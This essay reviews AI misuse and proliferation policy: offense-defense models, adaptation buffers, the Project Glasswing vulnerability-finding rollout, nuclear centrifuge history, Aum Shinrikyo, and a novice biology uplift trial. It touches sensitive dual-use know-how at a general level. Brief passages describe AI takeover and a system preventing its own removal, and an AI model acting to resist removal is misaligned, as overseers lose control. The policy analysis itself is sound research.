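The third assumption, that developers can use only what they train, makes the head start look much longer than it is. If the large investor publishes its model's weights, anyone with the chips to run the model can use it from that day, rather than from the later dates in the table. The same happens if a thief posts the weights online. Open-weight models now trail the frontier by months, far less than a comparison of budgets would suggest. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

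A leader can also reach a point where further improvement is barely possible. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra investment has improved them very little since. When a field nears such a *performance ceiling*, the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so smaller developers catch up. For dangerous capabilities, this doesn't affect how soon an attacker gets the model, but the defender no longer has a better one. The defender may still have more chips, and could use them to run a great many copies of a model no more capable than the attacker's.

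Some head starts are wasted because no one notices them. A developer that doesn't test for a capability may learn of it only from its customers, some of them possibly malicious. Some dangerous models may also be cheap to train from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took about a thousandth of the compute used for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from about the same time. A biological design tool of that size could first appear in a university laboratory, and monitoring the largest data centres would give no warning of it.

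The most serious exception is where attack is much easier than defence, because a better model and several years' notice may not be enough to prepare a defence. Pilz and colleagues suspect, for example, that even a very good protein predictor might not readily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. A program that finds flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and Tucker and colleagues had already noted that the effect of wider access on misuse depends on how quickly defences improve alongside it.

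### When attackers and defenders both get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that whether a kind of conflict favours attack or defence can change with the amount that both sides invest, although it is often described as fixed. In their example, a country builds a wall along its border. An attacker can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so doubling its length to cover the whole border makes it far more than twice as useful.

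Their model of cyberattacks concerns *zero-days*, flaws in a program that its developers and users don't yet know about. Suppose that a program contains *N* flaws, and that the attacker and the defender each find flaws at random. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, where neither number exceeds *N*. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of zero-days is

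*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*.

With 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides, the results are as follows.

| Flaws that each side finds | Zero-days left to the attacker |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 |
| 90 | 9 |
| 100 | 0 |

When the attacker and defender both put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly help the attacker. Past the halfway point, the defender has found so many flaws that the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling* and find the same pattern in a model of armies trying to break through a defended front.

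A head start helps because it lets the defender search harder for flaws than the attacker does. If the defender always puts in three times the attacker's effort, the attacker in this example never has more than about eight zero-days, compared with a peak of 25 when effort is equal. The defender would also benefit if both sides used similar AI tools, since they would then tend to find the same flaws.

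The model leaves out several things, including the new flaws that programmers keep adding. More important, it assumes a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, even though the defender still has to fix it.

The pattern also depends on the defender being able to cover every possible line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way long before there were enough to block every path. If each interceptor has an even chance of hitting its target, an average of five missiles get through when ten interceptors face ten missiles, and fifty get through when a hundred face a hundred, so more investment on both sides leaves the ship worse off.

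They leave attacks with pathogens to later work. The difficulty of predicting which pathogen an attacker will choose is one reason to prefer general defences, such as protective equipment that works against many airborne germs, over a vaccine against a single pathogen.

### Which target a control can hit

Toner uses the two kinds of cost to distinguish two aims a restriction can have. A policy with a *frontier target* concerns whichever models are most capable at the time. A policy with a *fixed-capability target* concerns one ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Misuse by terrorists is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help them make smallpox need not be the best in the world.

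Export controls on chips can plausibly limit how many actors build a cluster of several hundred thousand of them, but they cannot stop somebody from running eight in a basement. Toner points out that a task that once required a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop within a couple of years. As in her uranium example, a government that kept trying to control a fixed capability would intrude on more people each year and catch a smaller share of those it was looking for.

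This objection applies to only one use of the controls that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Toner thinks some of the controls are promising for frontier targets. For example, she doubts that building restrictions into chips would stop terrorists, but she thinks similar features might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on advanced AI.

She also suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation want less than they seem to. When she presses them, they often say they expect very fast progress, worry at least as much about AI systems taking over as about terrorists, and want dangerous capabilities held back for only a year or two. Toner supports such a delay but objects to presenting it as a permanent campaign against misuse, which sounds to everyone else like a call for endless surveillance.

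### Using the time

Toner calls the interval between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, but most attackers cannot do it yet.

For cybersecurity, she would use the buffer to teach the operators of power and water systems about coming attacks, build the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines and antivirals that work against many pathogens, stockpiling protective equipment, and expanding disease monitoring. Much of this work doesn't require AI. She adds that she is an expert in neither field and means these suggestions only as a sketch.

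There are two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, as most leading companies do. Researchers can also start it earlier by working out which capabilities are coming. Uplift trials are meant to help with this by measuring how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in making known biological threats, so she concluded that the buffer for that capability had begun.

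*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a more systematic way to look for defences. It distinguishes *capability-modifying* measures, which change what developers build or who can get it, from *adaptation*, which takes both as given and tries to reduce the harm. In the paper's comparison to climate policy, adaptation is like building sea walls rather than cutting emissions.

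Adaptation can work at three points. *Avoidance* makes a harmful use harder or less attractive to attempt, *defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and *remedy* limits the damage if it succeeds. If a terrorist group wanted to use AI to shut down a city's electricity, governments could cooperate across borders to find and prosecute its members, and utilities could use AI to find and fix flaws in their software. If the attack still succeeded, hospitals with backup power could carry on, and engineers who had practised restarting the grid could restore power sooner.

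Unlike secrecy and export controls, each of these would still work if a thief published the model. Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring the result, and they define *resilience* as a society's capacity to keep repeating that cycle. But adaptation can be very slow. Governments took decades to act on the harms of smoking after those harms were widely understood, so an extra year or two to prepare would not have helped much.

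### Where preparation may not be enough

Toner acknowledges that her strategy might fail. She says she does not like our chances if AI progresses so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and international crises. Infrastructure operators might be unable to change their habits in time. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no time to prepare.

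Her case also doesn't cover AI takeover, because people have long experience of adapting when criminals and enemies use new tools, but no experience of living with machines more capable than themselves.

Suppose the leading developer finds it has built a system that nobody could control, and decides not to use it. Under the model of Pilz and colleagues, efficiency keeps improving, so each year more developers can build the same thing. When the danger is misuse, the leader's caution gives time to prepare defences. It is hard to say what the defence against an uncontrollable system would be, since the leader's own most capable models might be uncontrollable too. Pilz and colleagues consider an agreement among developers to pause, but expect it to work only while few of them have the capability. They accept that governments may still have to restrict the development of such systems, and of capabilities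 that heavily favour attack.

Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, ministries and armies hand over one decision after another to AI because it seems to decide better. Their defences include requiring human approval for important decisions, and their remedies include removing harmful AI decision-makers from their posts. This could work well while people can still remove them, but it would not work against a system that can prevent its own removal.

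### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, tried something very close to what Toner had recommended. It had trained a general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding software flaws and writing exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

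Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to defenders. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, with a focus on power, water, healthcare and communications, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

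Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. If other developers had only kept to the trend, one of them would have matched Mythos Preview by about November 2026. A jump ahead of the trend gives defenders less notice than they expected.

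The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also put a great deal of money into the search, and Epoch AI could not rule out that older models would have found many of the same flaws on a similar budget. In curl, heavily checked software whose maintainers had already used other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mainly in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws matter.

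Defenders used the time. In an update on 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, fared much worse. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported about 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed only 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic called this a genuine problem, but noted that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, and it expected many more fixes soon.

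By November those 90 days were long over. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record of its open-source work, with only 217 marked as fixed. Maintainers have probably not seen many of these findings, since Anthropic checks most of them before passing them on. But even if all 217 fixes were for the 530 serious flaws that maintainers had heard about by May, the record would show fewer than half of those flaws as fixed. Maintainers may have fixed some flaws without announcing it. And as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out, the record leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products, and those fixes could be most of the benefit.

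A small change to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model shows why the shortage of fixes matters. Suppose that defenders fix only a fraction *q* of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. With equal effort *x* on both sides, the attacker is left with *x* × (1 − *qx*/*N*) flaws. If *q* is above one half, this number rises and then falls as *x* grows, as before. If *q* is below one half, the number never falls, so better search tools always help the attacker. A company that repairs its own code can probably keep *q* above one half, but a volunteer with a full-time job and several hundred unread reports may not be able to. For open-source software, the most valuable use of a buffer might be to pay people to write and install fixes, even if that means finding fewer flaws.

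So far there is little sign of disaster. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and knew of attackers exploiting only two, though nobody sees every attack. It is less clear how much longer defenders will have to prepare. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, written in late June, Uren (2026) interpreted a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of five allied countries, including the United States and Britain, to mean that they no longer thought it possible to keep such skills in friendly hands.

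Software may also be the easiest place to try this strategy. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks may have been enough for the defenders who control important software, because they could use the model itself to find flaws and then send out fixes. The human immune system can't be fixed this way, and vaccines, disease monitoring and stockpiles of equipment take far longer to build. Governments that wait for a model with dangerous biological skills will probably start too late.

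## The view that skill, organisation and motive matter more than price

Advocates of restriction and advocates of preparation both expect a dangerous capability to spread once enough people can afford it. Some scholars who study how weapons spread doubt that price matters that much. They point to states and armed groups that could afford a new weapon but never acquired it, either because they lacked the skill or organisation or because they did not want it. If these scholars are right, a fall in price helps only actors who have the skill, organisation and motive but not the money.

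### Money and organisation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls his account of how military innovations spread *adoption-capacity theory*. He uses "innovation" to mean a whole way of fighting, including the training and command that make new equipment useful. To adopt one, a state or group needs money and what Horowitz calls organisational capital, roughly the ability to change how it works. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, these two requirements determine how many actors adopt an innovation and what the others do instead.

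Carrier warfare requires a navy to spend heavily on ships and aircraft and to reorganise itself extensively around them. After the Second World War, aircraft carriers spread more readily than the ability to fight with them, and most naval powers looked for an alternative. Some sided with the United States and some stopped competing at sea. Many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten other countries' carriers and cost much less.

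Price alone does not determine which terrorist groups adopt suicide bombing. It costs very little, yet the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country, both successful with older methods, never used it, while al-Qaeda did. Horowitz's *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (2010) attributes the difference to organisation. Each attack kills a member, whose experience is lost, and in a group with several layers of command, several people can block a change of tactics. The paper adds that links between groups matter. Al-Qaeda reportedly sent members to study how Hezbollah had bombed the US Marine barracks in Lebanon in 1983, and they used what they learned against two American embassies in 1998.

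Nuclear weapons, unlike suicide bombing, cost an enormous amount but make few organisational demands. Horowitz therefore expects that more states will be able to acquire them as information spreads, more scientists gain nuclear experience and the price falls. His theory implies that a price cut has a large effect where money was the main obstacle and a very small one where the obstacle was organisation.

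The theory offers little reassurance about AI in general, because it predicts that chatbots will spread very fast, as they have. Renting one costs little, and users hardly have to change anything. But a group that wants to turn a chatbot's advice into a pathogen has to find recruits, run a laboratory and keep it secret, possibly for years. Cheaper AI doesn't obviously make a group better at these tasks.

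### Unable or unwilling

Horowitz tested the theory on 233 terrorist groups, using a group's age as a sign of how rigid it had become. Gilli and Gilli re-examined the case in *The spread of military innovations* (2014) and found that it did not support the theory once they corrected problems in the research design. Horowitz defended his work, and Gilli and Gilli replied in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015).

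Their complaint about how Horowitz measured age is hard to dismiss. He subtracted the year a group formed from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that existed only in 1983 therefore counted as 23 years old, and one that existed only in 2005 counted as one year old. So his figures show that groups founded more recently were more likely to use suicide attacks. Of the 41 groups that used them, 18 formed after 11 September 2001, and some of those 18 may have formed in order to carry out such attacks.

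Horowitz answers that the founding date is the right thing to measure, because groups formed before the tactic's debut in 1981 had already settled into other methods. But Gilli and Gilli point out that groups founded later also had more opportunities to watch others use the tactic. Those opportunities have nothing to do with a group's flexibility.

Another of their objections matters more for AI. Horowitz's test counts every group that did not adopt suicide bombing as unable to do so. Gilli and Gilli think that a group facing a weak army may have had less reason to adopt it, and they used the number of armoured vehicles per soldier to measure how hard each enemy was to attack by ordinary means. When they included this measure, the link between a group's age and adoption was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions of the analysis. Horowitz considers armour a poor guide,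 since suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations. He may well be right, but his test still doesn't distinguish groups that were unable to adopt the tactic from those that were unwilling.

That difference decides how much AI could change. A machine that supplies expertise can help a group that wanted a weapon and failed to make one. It does much less for a group that could have made one and chose not to. (Gilli and Gilli do not think organisation is irrelevant. They argue elsewhere that it has slowed the spread of drone warfare.)

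### How uranium enrichment became cheap

Nuclear weapons provide the best test of whether price drives proliferation, because one of the main ways to make them became much cheaper. A uranium bomb needs the isotope uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and enrichment raises that share. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp call producing enriched uranium or plutonium the most difficult step in building a nuclear weapon.

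During the Second World War the United States built a plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. It employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, covered 44 acres under a single roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. The gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium gas very fast to separate the isotopes by weight, made a plant on this scale unnecessary. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Scott Kemp, who writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. In 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million.

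Kemp is a nuclear engineer at MIT who used to advise the US State Department on nonproliferation. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014) uses the history of centrifuges in 20 countries to argue that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any material that export controls could deny them. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014), 17 of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges started with small, simple machines that export restrictions do not effectively cover. Fourteen of those 17 developed them far enough to make weapons material without foreign assistance.

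The programmes were also very small. The early American and British teams never had more than 15 technical staff, with modest educations and essentially no relevant knowledge, yet each team had a design ready for mass production in about 15 months. Australia's programme was the slowest on record and took almost six years, but it began with three people and never had more than six. Programmes with known dates took 25 months on average. A German firm offered an early centrifuge for $235 in 1959, or about $1,800 in 2012 dollars. On that basis, Kemp estimates that the centrifuges for a small weapons programme might cost less than $10 million, and that the building, pipes and control systems could cost more than the centrifuges.

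The 14 countries that managed without foreign assistance still had foreign knowledge. The Soviet Union perfected the basic centrifuge in 1953 with the help of captured German and Austrian scientists. One of them, Gernot Zippe, went home in 1956, and the United States soon hired him to rebuild it. The American government published his reports between 1958 and 1960. It then tried to classify centrifuge research at home and abroad, but copies of the reports had already spread worldwide, and almost all the new programmes started from them. Kemp's figures therefore measure how hard it is to build a centrifuge after somebody has published the principles. They may also slightly overstate how often countries succeeded, since a country that tried, failed and never attracted attention would not be on the list.

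In 1960 John McCone, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, warned that a centrifuge plant would be simple to house and hard to notice. A report by the commission's contractor Union Carbide, published by the National Security Archive, found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build one for a weapons programme, but would need help from more experienced countries to do it quickly.

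### Twenty centrifuge countries, nine nuclear powers

The officials were right about the centrifuges, but most of the expected bombs were never built. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) counts nine nuclear-armed states. All nine are on Kemp's list, counting Russia in place of the Soviet Union. The other eleven countries on the list are Australia, Brazil, Germany, Iran, Iraq, Italy, Japan, Libya, the Netherlands, South Africa and Sweden. South Africa did build nuclear weapons, with uranium from a different enrichment process, and later dismantled them. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only Pakistan used centrifuges to make its first bomb.

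Price cannot explain this pattern, because almost any government can find $20 million. In an interview with MIT News, *3 Questions* (2014), Kemp said that most countries with this technology seem content to know that they could build a weapon if they ever needed one, and that they prefer good economic and security relations with countries such as the United States to having one. Most countries have also kept to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts only nine countries known or suspected to have done secret nuclear work after joining the treaty. In Sytsma's terms, the cost of a bomb, *c*, has fallen a long way, but for most governments it is still higher than the bomb's value, *v*.

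Sweden and Italy are therefore hard to reconcile with the view that falling costs lead more or less automatically to proliferation. The same record also weakens the claim, often made by advocates of supply controls, that those controls kept the number of nuclear powers small. Export controls did not stop those countries from getting centrifuges, so they cannot explain why the countries did not use the machines to build bombs. Detection does not explain it either. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it some 34 years later, when the Russians disclosed it. Libya's programme went unnoticed for about 16 years.

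Kemp does not want to abolish the controls. They still make it harder to build high-performance centrifuges or to get a bomb by other routes, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study. They also make things harder for a government that runs its programmes badly. Libya bought centrifuge technology from the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen designs from his employer in the Netherlands, but still failed because it could not organise a stable development programme. Kemp told MIT News that knowing how to run a research and development programme is the hard part that remains.

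Khan's help may even have left his customers worse off. The design he sold was far more complicated than the simple Soviet machine, and the documents were incomplete. Intelligence services were watching him, so buying from him also exposed his customers. Kemp thinks Pakistan itself would probably have gone faster if it had started with a simpler design.

The centrifuge record can't show how many leaders never started a programme because their advisers told them it would be too difficult. If there were many, difficulty has prevented more bombs than Kemp's argument implies. The eleven countries' restraint could also end much faster than they could have built a centrifuge plant from nothing. A government that has relied on an American promise of protection for 60 years may reconsider if it stops believing the promise, and a low price leaves little else to stop it.

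### Aum Shinrikyo and tacit knowledge

Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the Tokyo subway attack, is the best-known example of a private group that tried to make biological weapons. Unlike a government, it did not have to worry about losing allies or having its cities attacked. It had a lot of money, its own laboratories, members with scientific training and a leader who wanted to kill on a large scale. From 1990 it tried to produce botulinum toxin and later anthrax, and it released both in and around Tokyo. There is no record of these attacks killing anyone. The anthrax that members sprayed from the roof of a cult building in 1993 was a strain used in animal vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and had already killed people with sarin the year before the subway attack.

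Aum had both money and motive for its biological programme, so its failure supports the view that skill and organisation matter more than price. But it supports that view only while skill is scarce, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar group with AI guidance to cause far more harm. With good advice, Aum's members might have learned that they had the wrong strain. Advice would have helped less with their secrecy and haste, or with a leader whom nobody could safely contradict.

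Some expertise is also hard to pass on as advice. *Tacit knowledge* is skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words, such as keeping cells free of contamination or seeing at a glance that they are dying. It helps explain why Khan's stolen drawings were of so little use, while the German engineers who worked in person with Iraq and South Africa sped up those countries' centrifuge programmes. Al-Qaeda's visit to Hezbollah looks like another attempt to learn from people with practical experience.

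But the small centrifuge teams suggest that the need for tacit knowledge delays newcomers without keeping them out permanently. The American and British engineers had never built a centrifuge, and they learned what they needed in a little over a year of trying. A government can give a team that much time, but a terrorist group hiding from the police may not be able to, so its chances depend a good deal on whether something can shorten the learning.

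### Whether AI can supply the skill

Allison and Herzog think AI may do this for nuclear weapons. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, are trained on scientific papers and technical manuals, and could guide less experienced staff through work that used to require specialists. Nobody has to build a model for that purpose, because developers already want their models to be good at mathematics, coding and science, since broad ability sells. A model trained for drug discovery may therefore also be able to provide a good deal of information about explosives.

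Allison and Herzog cite the more optimistic view of Montgomery, who suggests that states may struggle to fit new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they have with earlier ones that were complex and needed tacit knowledge and capable institutions. Allison and Herzog reply that AI differs because people everywhere already use it. They compare it to drones in Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's military drone operations.

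The comparison is weaker than it looks. The racers already knew how to fly drones, which was the skill the army needed, whereas someone who is good at using a chatbot has not thereby learned to run an enrichment plant. An AI system could perhaps have filled the gaps in Libya's documents, but the government would still have had to keep a team together for several years. (A system that could plan and manage the work by itself would weaken this reply considerably.)

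Allison and Herzog also offer a formal model, which concerns the chance of getting caught. Their index subtracts the world's ability to detect a secret programme from a proliferator's ability to hide one:

*RAI*(*t*) = *P*(*t*) − *D*(*t*).

They start *P* at 20 and *D* at 50, so the index begins at −30, meaning the detectors are ahead. *P* then grows along a smooth curve driven by commercial AI, while *D* improves in occasional jumps, as it has tended to after crises such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. If *P* grows fast enough, the index turns positive and hiding becomes attractive. However, they chose the starting values to represent the present balance rather than measuring them, and they describe the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. Finding out whether AI can stand in for skilled people will take experiments.

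### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such experiment in a working laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, eight weeks to teach themselves a set of biological techniques. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with every known AI tool blocked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

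The participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: measuring small amounts of liquid accurately, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring genetic material. Together these tasks resemble how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus here was harmless. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose the right materials from a long list that included irrelevant ones. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

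Hong and colleagues decided beforehand to judge the trial by how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those with good attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% |

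The first row shows no benefit from AI, but the numbers are so small that one more success in the AI group would have made the two groups equal. In cell culture, the AI group did better and finished about six days sooner, though the difference in success among all participants fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps across the four tasks after the first, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

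They also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, chosen after seeing the results, and estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly hindered novices or more than doubled their success rate, but it very probably did not triple it. A "modest" benefit could still increase the danger substantially. In Sotos's model, making every holder 1.4 times as likely to cause a catastrophe would cut a median survival time of 69 years to about 49, and a factor of 2.62 would cut it to about 26.

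The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks proved much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. A separate panel of biologists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the actual success rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

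The steps where the novices got stuck are more informative than the number who finished. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like. The novices did much worse at DNA assembly, which required correct genetic sequences and the right reagents. The AI models often got these wrong. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the internet group, but was no more likely to order the right ones.

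This result is surprising if the tacit-knowledge argument is right. Many novices learned one of the skills that supposedly require a mentor. The AI models' help was inadequate on an analysis problem that the novices could have solved at a screen, and developers know how to improve models on such problems.

### From mid-2025 models to those of late 2026

Participants in the trial mostly used models that are now old, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. All three companies have since released much stronger models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate for frontier models. They mention newer systems, specialised for biology, that make far fewer errors when analysing sequences. If better models had removed only the difficulty of the DNA task, more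 people would have finished the core sequence, but we can't tell from this trial how many more, because virus production was also very difficult.

People may also have become better at using AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. The AI group's faith in AI declined over the weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. But those who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least, so more practice might not have made much difference with these models.

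The trial was also easier in other ways than a real attack would be. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory, legal materials and safety training, and they split the work into separate tasks, some of them simplified. An attacker would have to obtain the equipment and materials, possibly despite controls on physical inputs, and combine all the steps. The filters missing from the trial might also block an ordinary customer's dangerous questions. A 5% success rate in the trial therefore doesn't measure an attacker's chance of making a dangerous virus.

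Yet a low success rate for individuals may not be reassuring if a group can recruit several of them. Nine of the 153 participants, or about 6%, finished the core tasks. If ten such people worked separately, and their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would finish would be about 45%. Only a group with money and patience could arrange this, but Aum had plenty of money and could choose members who had studied science.

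Aum illustrates the largest gap in the evidence. Hong and colleagues tested complete beginners who worked alone. A trained biologist may get much more from the same model, because they can tell when it is wrong and think of the right follow-up question, which a beginner often cannot do. The worrying case is probably a small team with one or two half-qualified members, and this trial provides almost no evidence of how much AI would help such a team.

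It will be hard to run trials of this kind fast enough to keep up with new models. This one ended in August 2025, and by the time Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, developers had released newer models. Tests on a computer are quicker to repeat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much AI helped 57 novices on eight sets of problems, several of them in virology, and researchers could in principle repeat the test for each new model. But the participants did no laboratory work, such as keeping cells alive, so such tests cannot replace laboratory trials. Governments that want to know whether lack of skill is still a barrier will need to pay for larger trials, with partly trained teams as well as beginners, and start them before each new generation of models comes out.

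If those trials eventually show that AI supplies the missing skill, this view will rest on its claim about motive. Decades of evidence support that claim for states, but motive is a much weaker safeguard against Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whose members have no alliances to lose and do not care what others think of them.

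## The view that wide access is safer than restriction

Rules that keep a dangerous tool from attackers usually keep it from many defenders too, so some researchers think restricting AI could do more harm than good, even if it stops some attacks. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They predict that AI will spread through society gradually and under human control, much as electricity did, and they reject nonproliferation as a policy.

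Someone who doubts the prediction can still accept the policy. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two may be right about what governments should do precisely because AI is so unusual, since defenders must not slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### Defences that work whichever model the attacker has

An attacker who wants to trick an employee into giving away a password might ask an AI model to summarise the employee's public posts, and then to write a friendly, persuasive email. A model given only the second request has no way to distinguish a fraudster from a marketing department. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that training models to refuse dangerous requests will either block many honest users or miss many attackers. They would rather strengthen mail filters, browsers that block fake websites, and staff training, which help whether a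 person or an AI wrote the email.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose identity checks, which would give a model's developer some of the missing context. But a model that needs a user's private data to judge their intentions creates a new risk that somebody will steal the data.

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan add the precedent of fuzzers, programs that feed odd inputs to other software to see what makes it fail. Fuzzers and similar tools have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone can download them. These tools helped defenders a great deal because defenders could examine their own systems more closely than an outsider could, and because the security industry paid for much of the work. The early internet was less secure, and Kapoor and Narayanan recall that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search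 engines.

Wide access also lets more people invent defences. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe worries that strict release rules will hold back startups and independent researchers who work on behalf of defenders. Writing for a law-and-economics blog that favours markets over regulation, Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices. Open models that run on the devices themselves might spot phishing and check activity logs cheaply.

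A little arithmetic shows when these benefits outweigh the danger. Suppose that a restriction fails to stop a fraction *L* of would-be attackers, who steal the model or find an equivalent, and that the others do no harm without it. Under open access all of them get the model, but defenders have it too, which cuts each attack's chance of success to a fraction *d* of what it was under restriction. Open access then leads to fewer successful attacks when

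*d* < *L*.

If the restriction lets half the attackers through, open access is safer if it cuts each attack's chance of success by more than half. If only 1% get through, open access would have to cut that chance by more than 99%. Falling costs raise *L*, the share who get through, because more attackers can find or build an equivalent model. Kapoor and Narayanan think *L* is already high, since they expect publicly available models to match the frontier within a few months.

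### What makes an intervention extraordinary

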